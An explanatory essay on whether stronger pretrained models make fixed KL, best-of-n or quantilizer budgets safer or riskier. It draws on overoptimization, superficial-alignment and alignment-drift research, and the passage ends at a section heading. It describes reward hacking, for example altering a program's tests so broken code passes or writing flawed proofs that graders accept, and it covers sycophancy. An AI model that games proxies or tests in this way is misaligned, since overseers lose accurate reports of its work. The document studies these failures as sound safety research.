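# Whether Stronger Pretrained Models Make a Fixed Conservatism Budget Safer or Riskier

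## Budgets that limit how far a model is optimized from its starting point

A conservatism budget is a fixed limit on how far optimization may move a language model's behavior from its starting point. Developers set such limits because the scores they optimize only approximate what they want, and the scores tend to be less accurate for outputs unlike those the starting model already produces. As starting models improve, a limit that suited one may not suit its successor. People disagree about whether a better starting model makes the same limit safer or riskier, partly because they conflate quantities that need separate names.

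### Proxy rewards and overoptimization

Pretraining teaches a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then change its behavior through post-training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) followed a typical sequence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took pretrained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, trained them briefly on demonstration answers written by people, and then optimized them against a numerical score from a reward model. A reward model is another language model, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model being optimized step by step so that high-scoring answers become more frequent.

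A score of this kind is a proxy reward, a substitute for the gold reward, which is the true quality of the answer and is impractical to measure on every output. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a city that wants shorter commutes but measures average vehicle speed. When people drive as they usually do, faster traffic means shorter trips. But a traffic system optimized only for measured speed could hold most cars on side streets without sensors so that a few could drive fast on the main road, and everyone else would arrive late. The paper reports simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, along with a language-model task. In each, the proxy tracked the true reward under ordinary behavior. When reinforcement learning optimized the proxy without restraint, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below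 that of the starting behavior.

An exploit is an output that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the gold reward. Excessive length is a common source of exploits. If longer answers were better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward begins to fall. According to *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, such a run appears to be going well during training because the training reward keeps climbing, but later evaluations peak and then decline.

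Finding the point where further optimization starts to lower the true reward requires measuring that reward, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and his co-authors therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against the small models and used the large model's scores as the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell.

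### KL divergence and what a behavior costs

In this literature a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reference policy is the one from which a budget measures distance. It may be the base model or a later checkpoint; in the experiments just described it was the model after training on demonstrations. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new policy π from the reference policy:

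$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right]$$

To compute the KL divergence, one draws outputs from the new policy, divides each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret it as the amount of evidence an observer should expect to gather, from watching the new policy act, that the new policy rather than the reference policy is acting.

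Limiting KL divergence from a reference policy is appealing for safety because the divergence depends on the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. If the reference policy almost never takes some disastrous action, a policy that takes it regularly has a very large ratio for that action and a large divergence. "RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do," a 2024 paper by Cohen and his co-authors, is named for this idea. It says that all leading language models at the time were reinforcement learners held close, in KL divergence, to a purely predictive base model, and it criticizes this practice.

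If the reference policy shows a behavior with probability *p*, we can build a new policy that always shows it by sampling from the reference policy until the behavior appears and keeping that output. The new policy keeps the outputs with the behavior in their original proportions, but each is now 1/*p* times as likely. The logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities is therefore ln(1/*p*) for every output, and so is its average, the KL divergence from the reference policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states the same result for taking the first sample that falls in a chosen subset of outputs. No policy that always shows the behavior can have a smaller KL divergence. This minimum, ln(1/*p*) nats, is the behavior's elicitation cost.

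A budget too small to make a behavior certain can still allow it to become more likely. Raising its probability from *p* to a higher value *a* uses at least *a* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1−*a*) ln((1−*a*)/(1−*p*)) nats, which can be far less than making it certain would require.

| Probability under the reference policy | Nats to make it certain | Nats to make it happen half the time | Nats to make it happen one time in ten |
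|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 1.06 |

A KL divergence of about one nat from the reference policy is enough for an exploit to go from one in a million outputs to one in ten. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, and a minority of outputs can account for most of it.

How strict a budget is also depends on what it covers. When a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, divergence adds up over the text, so 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of a thousand tokens. Cohen and colleagues define their budget over an agent's whole lifetime of actions, which is much stricter than applying the same number to each answer separately.

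### Four kinds of budget

A KL cap is the most literal version. The developer looks for the policy with the highest expected proxy reward *r* among all those within Δ nats of the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) \le \Delta$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) caps how far the policy moves from its starting point on average over prompts, so it may move a long way on some prompts if it stays close on others.

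More often the developer charges for divergence instead of capping it. The objective becomes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the penalty weight β is a price in units of reward per nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe most alignment methods as attempts to solve this problem. Its exact solution is the reference policy with every output reweighted by its reward:

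$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. As Mroueh notes, the capped problem has a solution of the same form, but the divisor of the reward is whatever value brings the divergence to exactly Δ, rather than one the developer chooses. (Mroueh's β is the inverse of the one here.) A cap therefore fixes the divergence in nats and lets the penalty weight vary, while a fixed penalty weight lets the divergence vary. For any single model, a cap can be converted to an equivalent penalty weight and back, but the conversion may differ for another model.

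The exponential makes the optimized policy sensitive to the penalty coefficient β. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a thousand outputs and the proxy reward scores it 3 points above everything else, then with β at 1 the exploit's weight grows by a factor of e³, about 20, and it appears in roughly 2% of outputs. With β at 0.5, the factor is e⁶, about 403, and the exploit appears in 29% of outputs, at a divergence of only 1.4 nats from the reference policy.

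He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the same penalty in image generators. Without it, optimizing a common score for legible lettering produced good lettering but noisy images with blurry backgrounds. Their method applies the penalty only to the outputs whose reward looks least trustworthy, around a tenth of each batch, and periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the model in training. Replacing the reference helps the model keep learning, but it means the budget limits movement since the last snapshot, not total movement from the original model. A penalty is also weaker when the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare. In that case, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

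Best-of-*n* requires no further training of the model. The developer draws *n* outputs from the reference policy, scores them all with the proxy reward, and keeps the winner. The budget is *n*. To find its cost in nats, replace each output by its rank under the reference policy, a number *u* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of *n* draws has density *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln *u* under that density is −1/*n*. The divergence of the winner from a single draw is then

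$$\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-4 therefore has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the starting model. Best-of-1,000 has about 5.9 and best-of-60,000, the largest that Gao and colleagues ran, has about 10, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Drawing more samples can at most make the good output certain, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to right when each output is very unlikely and *n* is small enough that the same output rarely appears twice. Long free-form answers usually meet these conditions, but short answers and models that nearly always give the same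 reply do not. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, each output has a different reward, and the distribution function of the rewards is continuous and strictly increasing.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction *q* in proportion to how often the reference policy takes them. When *q* is 1, it imitates the reference policy. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches always choosing the action with the highest proxy reward among those the reference policy would ever take. Quantilizing amounts to conditioning the reference policy on the top *q* of outcomes, so its KL divergence from that policy is ln(1/*q*) nats, ignoring ties at the cutoff.

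A quantilizer limits expected harm even when no one knows where the proxy reward goes wrong. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) gives the central lemma that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the reference policy does. Weighting each action's harm by its probability then shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, which does at most ten times the reference policy's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which does at most a hundred times. Taylor's 2016 paper also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected proxy reward.

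The bound depends on two conditions. First, hidden effects may be harmful, but their benefits must be limited. Otherwise large benefits could cancel large damage, making the reference policy look harmless on average, and the quantilizer might select the damaging actions. Second, the bound covers only a single choice. Two quantilized choices in a row, each at *q* = 0.1, can make a harmful pair of actions up to 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

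Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the goal was to travel without falling. Agents that maximized the stated reward gamed it in all three tasks, and quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at *q* = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

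### Why equal nats do not mean equal optimization

Comparing all four budgets in nats is misleading because best-of-*n* and quantilizers limit how much likelier any single output can become, while a KL cap limits only the average increase in log probability across the optimized model's outputs. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in a million outputs. Best-of-100 moves at most 3.6 nats from the starting model and cannot make any output more than a hundred times likelier, so the exploit's probability stays at or below one in ten thousand. With a KL cap of 3.6 nats and a proxy reward that places the exploit far above everything else, the optimal policy produces the exploit in about 31% of outputs.

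Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-*n* searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows roughly with ln *n*. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that divergence can come from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal within a few nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. KL budgets are therefore comparable only within one method.

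### What counts as a stronger model

"Stronger" is also ambiguous. It can mean larger, as when Gao and his co-authors compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. It can mean better at prediction, so that the model gives higher probability to what people actually write. More training data can improve prediction without changing the model's size. Cohen and colleagues treat improvement in this sense, with a base policy that imitates trusted humans more closely as it sees more of their actions. "Stronger" can also mean more capable at tasks, with a higher gold reward before anyone has optimized the model against a proxy.

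Size, predictive accuracy and usefulness usually rise together, so people call all three "strength", but one can improve without the others. A near-perfect predictor of mediocre writers will write mediocre answers, and post-training can make a model much more useful without adding parameters. Gao et al. hypothesize that increasing the size of their policies only improved how accurately they modeled the human demonstrations. If so, their comparison of sizes was a comparison of predictive accuracy. A claim about budgets that holds for one kind of strength therefore needs separate support before it is applied to another.

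We can test whether a stronger pretrained model makes a fixed budget safer or riskier by optimizing two reference policies, one stronger than the other in a stated sense, with the same method, proxy reward, and value of Δ, β, *n* or *q*. We then compare how often the optimized policies produce exploits and how much harm those exploits do. The budget is safer with the stronger starting model if that model's exploits are fewer or milder, and riskier if they are more frequent or worse. Average gold reward is also relevant but isn't sufficient, because a stronger model may give better answers on average and still produce damaging exploits more often.

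Holding the proxy reward fixed is not always realistic. Gao and his co-authors kept the reward model the same when they changed the size of the policy, but they note that Bai and colleagues had earlier enlarged both together, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of a stronger policy from that of a better reward signal. The baseline for the penalty also matters. Penalties that compare an agent's effects with what would have happened had it done nothing do not depend on a reference policy in this way.

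## The view that stronger models are safer because good behavior is easier to elicit

One argument that stronger models are safer is that they need less optimization to behave well, so training has fewer chances to find outputs that exploit the proxy reward. Pretraining supplies the ability to answer questions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. Post-training adds little to that ability and mostly makes the wanted behavior more frequent. A stronger pretrained model starts out showing that behavior more often.

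Suppose a weaker model answers a hard question well once in 1,000 tries and a stronger model does so once in 10. Eliciting a good answer then takes 6.9 nats for the weaker model and 2.3 for the stronger one. With best-of-*n*, a developer needs 2,995 samples from the weaker model for a 95% chance of at least one good answer, but only 29 from the stronger one. Best-of-*n* makes an output at most *n* times as likely, so an exploit that both models write once in a million tries makes up at most 0.3% of the weaker model's selected answers and at most 0.003% of the stronger model's. This hundredfold reduction depends on the exploit being equally rare in both models and on the developer drawing fewer samples from the stronger one.

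Researchers have studied the claims about ability and selection closely, mostly by measuring models' task performance. They have given less attention to the claim that less optimization leads to fewer exploits. That claim rests mainly on arithmetic of this kind.

### Where the idea came from

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (Zhou et al., 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training selects abilities without creating them. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and post-training (which the paper calls alignment) teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it became a strong instruction follower.

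Later that year Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, which does not change the model's weights. It puts a few restyled example answers before the user's question, and the pretrained model continues in the same style. They also found that alignment often changes mainly stylistic words.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) compared both methods on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, the URIAL prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.7% to 4.9% and the larger model's from 6.6% to 17.7%. The larger model gained far more from a similarly small change, as the argument implies. Both still scored well below their fully post-trained chat versions, which reached 23.0% and 32.4%.

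The same comparison included harmful requests. Before any adaptation, the larger model had the worse average harm score, 4.34 against 3.84, on a scale where both chat models scored 1.00. The URIAL prompt lowered the scores to 1.23 and 1.29, which made both models almost as safe as the chat models. Training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, a small dataset known for making models helpful, instead raised the scores to 4.61 and 4.63, worse than before any adaptation. A model that is easy to change is therefore not necessarily easy to make safer, since a small intervention can also make it more harmful.

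### Measuring adaptation by the length of a program

The original superficial alignment hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so people could argue about it without disagreeing on any measurement. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defined it precisely in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They say "adapting" a model to a task instead of "aligning" it, to avoid confusion with the safety literature.

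A task in their framework consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. For math problems, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The complexity of a task *T* at performance level δ is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. The program may also have access to a model's weights θ, and the complexity given those weights is

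$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Without a model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to encode how to understand English as well as how to do arithmetic. If the program can use a good model's weights, it might only need to tell the model what to do. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many practical tasks that are complex without a pretrained model become simple with one. The drop in complexity is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

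No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore searched for short programs that worked, and each one they found gives an upper limit on the true complexity. They counted the Python script and any data or parameters it carried, and treated standard software libraries as free. They built programs in three ways:

- The program carries a compressed set of training examples, decompresses them using the model itself, and trains the model on them before answering.
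- The program carries an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's computation.
- The program carries a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights unchanged. URIAL belongs here.

Prompts performed best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. This places the LIMA and URIAL results, which had looked like separate arguments for the hypothesis, on a single curve of performance against program length.

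Before any adaptation, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion) solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The two smaller models never reached that score from their pretrained weights, however long the program.

| Pretrained model | GSM8K accuracy at or near its ceiling | Length of the program that reached it |
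|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 58.4% | about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Olmo3, 7B | 67.6% | about 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo3, 32B | 78.4% | about 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) |

On this task the largest model scored highest and needed the least added information, as the argument requires. But the comparison has weaknesses. SmolLM3 comes from a different developer and learned from different data, so only the two Olmo3 models differ mainly in size. The 3B model's program is about as large as a complete new set of its weights at 16 bits each, and that size may have been needed only for the last few points of accuracy. A stronger model also compresses the same examples into fewer bits because it predicts them better, which shortens its programs even if it learns no more from each example. Instruction following shows no such clear trend with size, since all three models reached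 their best scores on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey rules such as avoiding commas, with programs slightly longer than 10⁷ bits.

Post-trained checkpoints behaved differently. Increasing program length beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved their scores, and post-training raised the 3B model's best GSM8K accuracy from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from GSM8K training data in the post-training mix. Still, when a budget is measured from a post-trained checkpoint, much of the wanted behavior already takes few bits to elicit.

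### Why a short program is not a small KL divergence

The program's length, 4,358 bits, is the amount of information needed to specify a change to the model. It is counted once, whereas every answer adds to the KL divergence, so the length can't be read as a conservatism budget, small or large. At 0.69 nats per bit, it converts to about 3,000 nats, which would be an enormous KL divergence for a single answer, but the conversion is meaningless here because the two quantities measure different things.

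The length of a program that changes a model's answers doesn't determine how far those answers diverge from the reference policy. For example, a program that reverses the letters of every answer needs only a line of code, but the reference policy almost never writes backwards, so the divergence on a long answer would be very large. Conversely, if the reference policy answers each of a million yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin, a program that specifies one particular random list of answers needs about a million bits, but the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per question.

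For the math result, we can calculate a minimum divergence. If accuracy is the chance that a sampled answer is correct, then raising it from 29.6% to 72.2% requires at least 0.39 nats per answer on average, and raising it from 2.6% to 72.2% requires at least 2.05. The 32B model's starting accuracy was between 2.6% and 29.6%. The actual divergence could be much higher, since a prompt that improves the arithmetic also changes the wording and layout of every answer, and we can't tell how much higher from the program's length.

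Evidence that stronger models need shorter programs to elicit good behavior does not by itself show that they need a smaller KL cap. A short program can just as well elicit harmful behavior, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge how much easier releasing a model's weights would make an unsafe task.

### What the base model's coverage guarantees

A closer link to the elicitation cost comes from reinforcement learning theory. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much computation a learner needs to find a good policy when it can reach the language model only by drawing samples. Their answer depends on the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above its probability under the reference policy:

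$$C_{cov} = \sup_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response, and π* is the policy with the highest reward after a KL penalty with weight β. If the best policy always gives a good answer to some prompt and the reference policy does so once in 1,000 tries, the coefficient is at least 1,000. Its logarithm is therefore at least the elicitation cost of the good answer. A low coefficient means the base model already produces the good responses reasonably often, or "covers" them.

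Foster and colleagues proved that, for rewards that range over one unit and models with enough adjustable dimensions, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of *C*cov and e^(1/(2β)). An algorithm can avoid this only by requesting reward scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible when responses are long texts. The exponential term appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy can depart from the reference. With β at 0.1, no response can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it is under the reference.

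The proof uses a case in which one excellent response is hidden among a huge number of ordinary ones, and the reference policy rarely produces it. The learner can adjust the model blindly, trying one direction after another until it finds a setting that favors the hidden response, but the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Otherwise it has to sample from the reference policy until the response turns up, which takes about *C*cov draws. A stronger base model that produces such responses more often reduces the number of draws needed.

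Poor coverage does not have to increase the number of reward scores a learner needs. An earlier method called XPO needs a number of scores that depends on the model's dimensions and the desired accuracy, not on coverage, although no one has shown that it runs in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that draws many samples from the base model but requests reward scores only for pairs of responses that would teach it something new. The number of samples grows with the coverage coefficient, so the algorithm runs efficiently only when the base model already covers the good responses well, but it needs a modest number of scores either way. Simpler training methods that just sample from the current policy do need more reward scores when coverage is poor. For those methods, a stronger base model means requesting fewer scores, which gives some support to the claim that less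 selection means fewer chances to exploit the reward.

The theorem covers a simplified class of models, equivalent to freezing every layer except the last, and assumes that the reward scores are correct on average. The setting has no exploits, because the learner is supposed to maximize the reward itself. If a real proxy reward gave its highest score to an exploit, the exploit would take the place of the hidden response, and a base model that covered the exploit well would find it sooner. The coefficient also depends on the worst prompt, so a model may improve greatly on average and still have poor coverage by this measure because good answers to one kind of question remain rare.

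### How much a small change leaves out

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, doubted that a small amount of post-training is enough. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. Formatting and style errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors continued to fall with more data.

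They also compared training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and on 1,000 math problems. The model trained on LIMA solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the one trained on math solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the LIMA model's response better on 84.4% of the problems and the math model's better on 0.24%. If a developer had used that judge as the proxy reward, a light adjustment of style would have earned a high score for mostly wrong answers. Limiting post-training does not by itself prevent exploits, especially when the changes that raise the judge's score need the least training.

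Raghavendra and colleagues found that models with 70 billion parameters did better than models with 7 billion when given the same data, and in some cases improved more with each increase in data. A stronger model may therefore need fewer examples to reach a given standard but also improve more with further training. A developer who keeps training to get those gains will optimize the stronger model more.

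Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the disagreement comes from leaving out the performance target. Their definition includes this target, δ, because reaching a good score can take very little information even when reaching the best possible score takes a great deal. In their own results, a half-kilobyte program brought the 32B model to 72.2% on GSM8K, while far larger programs added only about six points. This answers the objection to the hypothesis but weakens the safety argument, because a developer saves optimization only by stopping at a fixed standard.

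Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by altering only its final linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. To measure it, they froze the rest of a base Llama 2 model and trained that layer to imitate the fully post-trained version. The adjusted model fully matched the chat models' scores on toxicity and harmful requests, but on average it recovered only 58% of the improvement in math and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. In one example, it laid out a bakery bill in the chat model's tidy style and computed each item correctly, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

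Most of the divergence between the base and chat models fell on roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and changing the final layer removed nearly all of it from those tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that these early differences are mainly stylistic. This suggests that much of a KL budget measured over whole answers may go to how an answer opens, while the harder improvements come later. It also suggests that refusing harmful requests is among the behaviors that need the least divergence to elicit, which is the most favorable evidence for the view that stronger models are safer.

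Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing only the final layer is a poor way to look for small changes. When they plotted this method for Olmo3-7B, it needed longer programs and reached lower scores than their other methods. They also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract. The math gap that Chen and colleagues found may therefore reflect the restriction they chose more than any lack of ability in the base model.

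Looking inside models gives more direct evidence that the ability is already present. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions to see what information they held, then compared this with the models' answers. The classifiers could tell true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. This fits the view that post-training brings out what pretraining supplied.

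By contrast, post-training on average made the models' answers less sensitive to whether a German text came from a person or an AI, although their internal states separated the two kinds of text well. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the change came during training on example dialogues and involved the early layers, not only the final ones. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news texts to the training data, the answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but were inverted on chat messages. A small amount of training therefore changed how a model used what it represented, though not always in the intended direction.

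Pretraining supplies unwanted behavior as well. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the attention heads behind a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion exist before post-training. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The base and instruction-tuned models shared seven of the ten heads with the strongest effects in the earlier layers, and nine of the ten in the later layers. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116. Agreeing with users often pleases the people who rate answers, so a model that makes desirable behavior easy to elicit may also make this exploit easy to elicit.

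### Whether larger models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, raise the possibility that stronger models lose good behavior more easily. They propose that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to their pretrained behavior when trained further. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data. Further training on new data worsens the compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, so the effects of alignment should fade first. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

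They tested the idea by saving three checkpoints during a single pass of post-training and comparing how hard it was to train the model forward to a later checkpoint's behavior or back to an earlier one's. Training back gave a lower loss in every comparison, across three datasets and three Llama models. The differences ranged from substantial to tiny, with losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721 for one pair of checkpoints.

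In another experiment they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Once the bad examples began, good behavior declined faster in the models that had trained on more good examples, then leveled off. The researchers call this effect rebound. It was stronger in Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters than in one with 0.5 billion, and stronger in the small model TinyLlama after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion.

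If the pattern holds for much larger models, good behavior that is easier to elicit may also be easier to undo. The evidence is limited because the models were small and Ji and colleagues leave open how elasticity changes quantitatively with size. The larger models may also have learned the bad examples faster because they learn most things faster, as Raghavendra and colleagues found for useful tasks. That would produce the same curves without any special pull toward pretrained behavior.

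Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, show that the drift depends heavily on the training data. They trained two aligned models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in different ways. Some runs used the examples with the largest gradients, which call for the biggest changes to the model's weights, and others used examples with gradients near the median. The Qwen model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training, 5.8% after training on the near-median examples, and 18.4% after training on the large-gradient examples.

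Bach and colleagues also measured the KL divergence of each resulting model from its pretrained and aligned versions. The large-gradient examples left both models closer to the pretrained version and farther from the aligned one. Many of these examples had very short answers, unlike the long ones the aligned models tended to write. The reversion that Ji and colleagues describe therefore seems real, but a developer can reduce it by choosing the training data. Bach and colleagues did not test whether it grows with model size.

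When a model drifts back toward its pretrained behavior, its KL divergence from the base model shrinks, so a KL budget measured from the base model would not restrict the drift. Whether the drift is safe depends on how the base model behaves, and in Chen and colleagues' tests the larger Llama 2 base model was more harmful than the smaller one. Measuring from an aligned checkpoint instead avoids this problem because the same drift then uses up the budget.

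### Cheaper good behavior and a fixed budget

There is fair evidence that stronger models need less information, fewer samples or less training to reach a given standard, at least on many tasks. This also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that their larger policy gained less from optimization than their smaller one. If this is right, a developer who moves to a stronger model can use a smaller budget. In the hard-question example, good answers require 6.9 nats with the weaker model and 2.3 with the stronger, so the developer could lower the KL cap to 2.3 nats and still get good answers every time.

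If the budget stays at 6.9 nats, the stronger model has 4.6 nats that it no longer needs for good answers. Optimization will keep using them for anything that raises the proxy reward, including exploits. Easier elicitation is therefore a reason to shrink the budget as models improve. Whether an unchanged budget becomes safer also depends on how much more likely exploits become in the stronger model.

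## The view that stronger models are riskier because they find exploits more efficiently

Many exploits require much of the same ability as honest work on the task. Examples include writing a flawed proof that a grader accepts and altering a program's tests so that broken code passes. A model too weak to do these things almost never does them, so optimization has little to amplify. A stronger pretrained model does them more often even before optimization, so a budget that kept them rare in a weaker model may not keep them rare in the stronger one.

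People often call this danger "stronger search", a phrase that covers two different improvements. Developers can improve the optimizer, so that it comes closer to the best policy the budget allows, or improve the reference policy, which changes what that best policy is.

### The ceiling a budget sets

The reference policy, proxy reward and KL cap together determine the highest expected proxy reward a policy can achieve within the cap. Real training falls short of this maximum, though a better algorithm or a longer run narrows the gap. The cap also limits how often a policy can use an exploit, because an exploit can become more common only until the minimum KL divergence required reaches the cap.

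Suppose a developer chooses a cap of 2 nats after a test run in which an exploit rose from one in a million outputs to 3%. Under that cap, the exploit can reach at most 18% of outputs, so better training methods could make it up to six times as common as in the test run.

A stronger reference policy raises the ceiling itself. The figures below assume that the proxy reward places the exploit above every other output.

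| Probability of the exploit under the reference policy | Ceiling with a KL cap of 2 nats | Ceiling with best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 8% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 18% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 9.5% |

With best-of-100, the ceiling grows almost in proportion to the exploit's starting probability. With a KL cap it grows slowly, because the KL divergence needed to make the exploit more likely depends on the logarithm of that starting probability. Under the cap, if an exploit becomes a billion times likelier under the reference policy, its ceiling rises from 8% to 39%.

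The reference policy still matters under a KL cap because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that it samples. A run that draws ten million outputs will sample an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 about a thousand times, but it will almost certainly never sample one that occurs once in a trillion, unless partial versions of that exploit earn reward along the way. A stronger reference policy therefore makes the ceiling easier to reach as well as higher.

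Some limits don't cap how far training can move the model. If a developer fixes only the number of training steps, a better optimizer can move the model farther in the same number of steps.

### Larger agents with no reference policy

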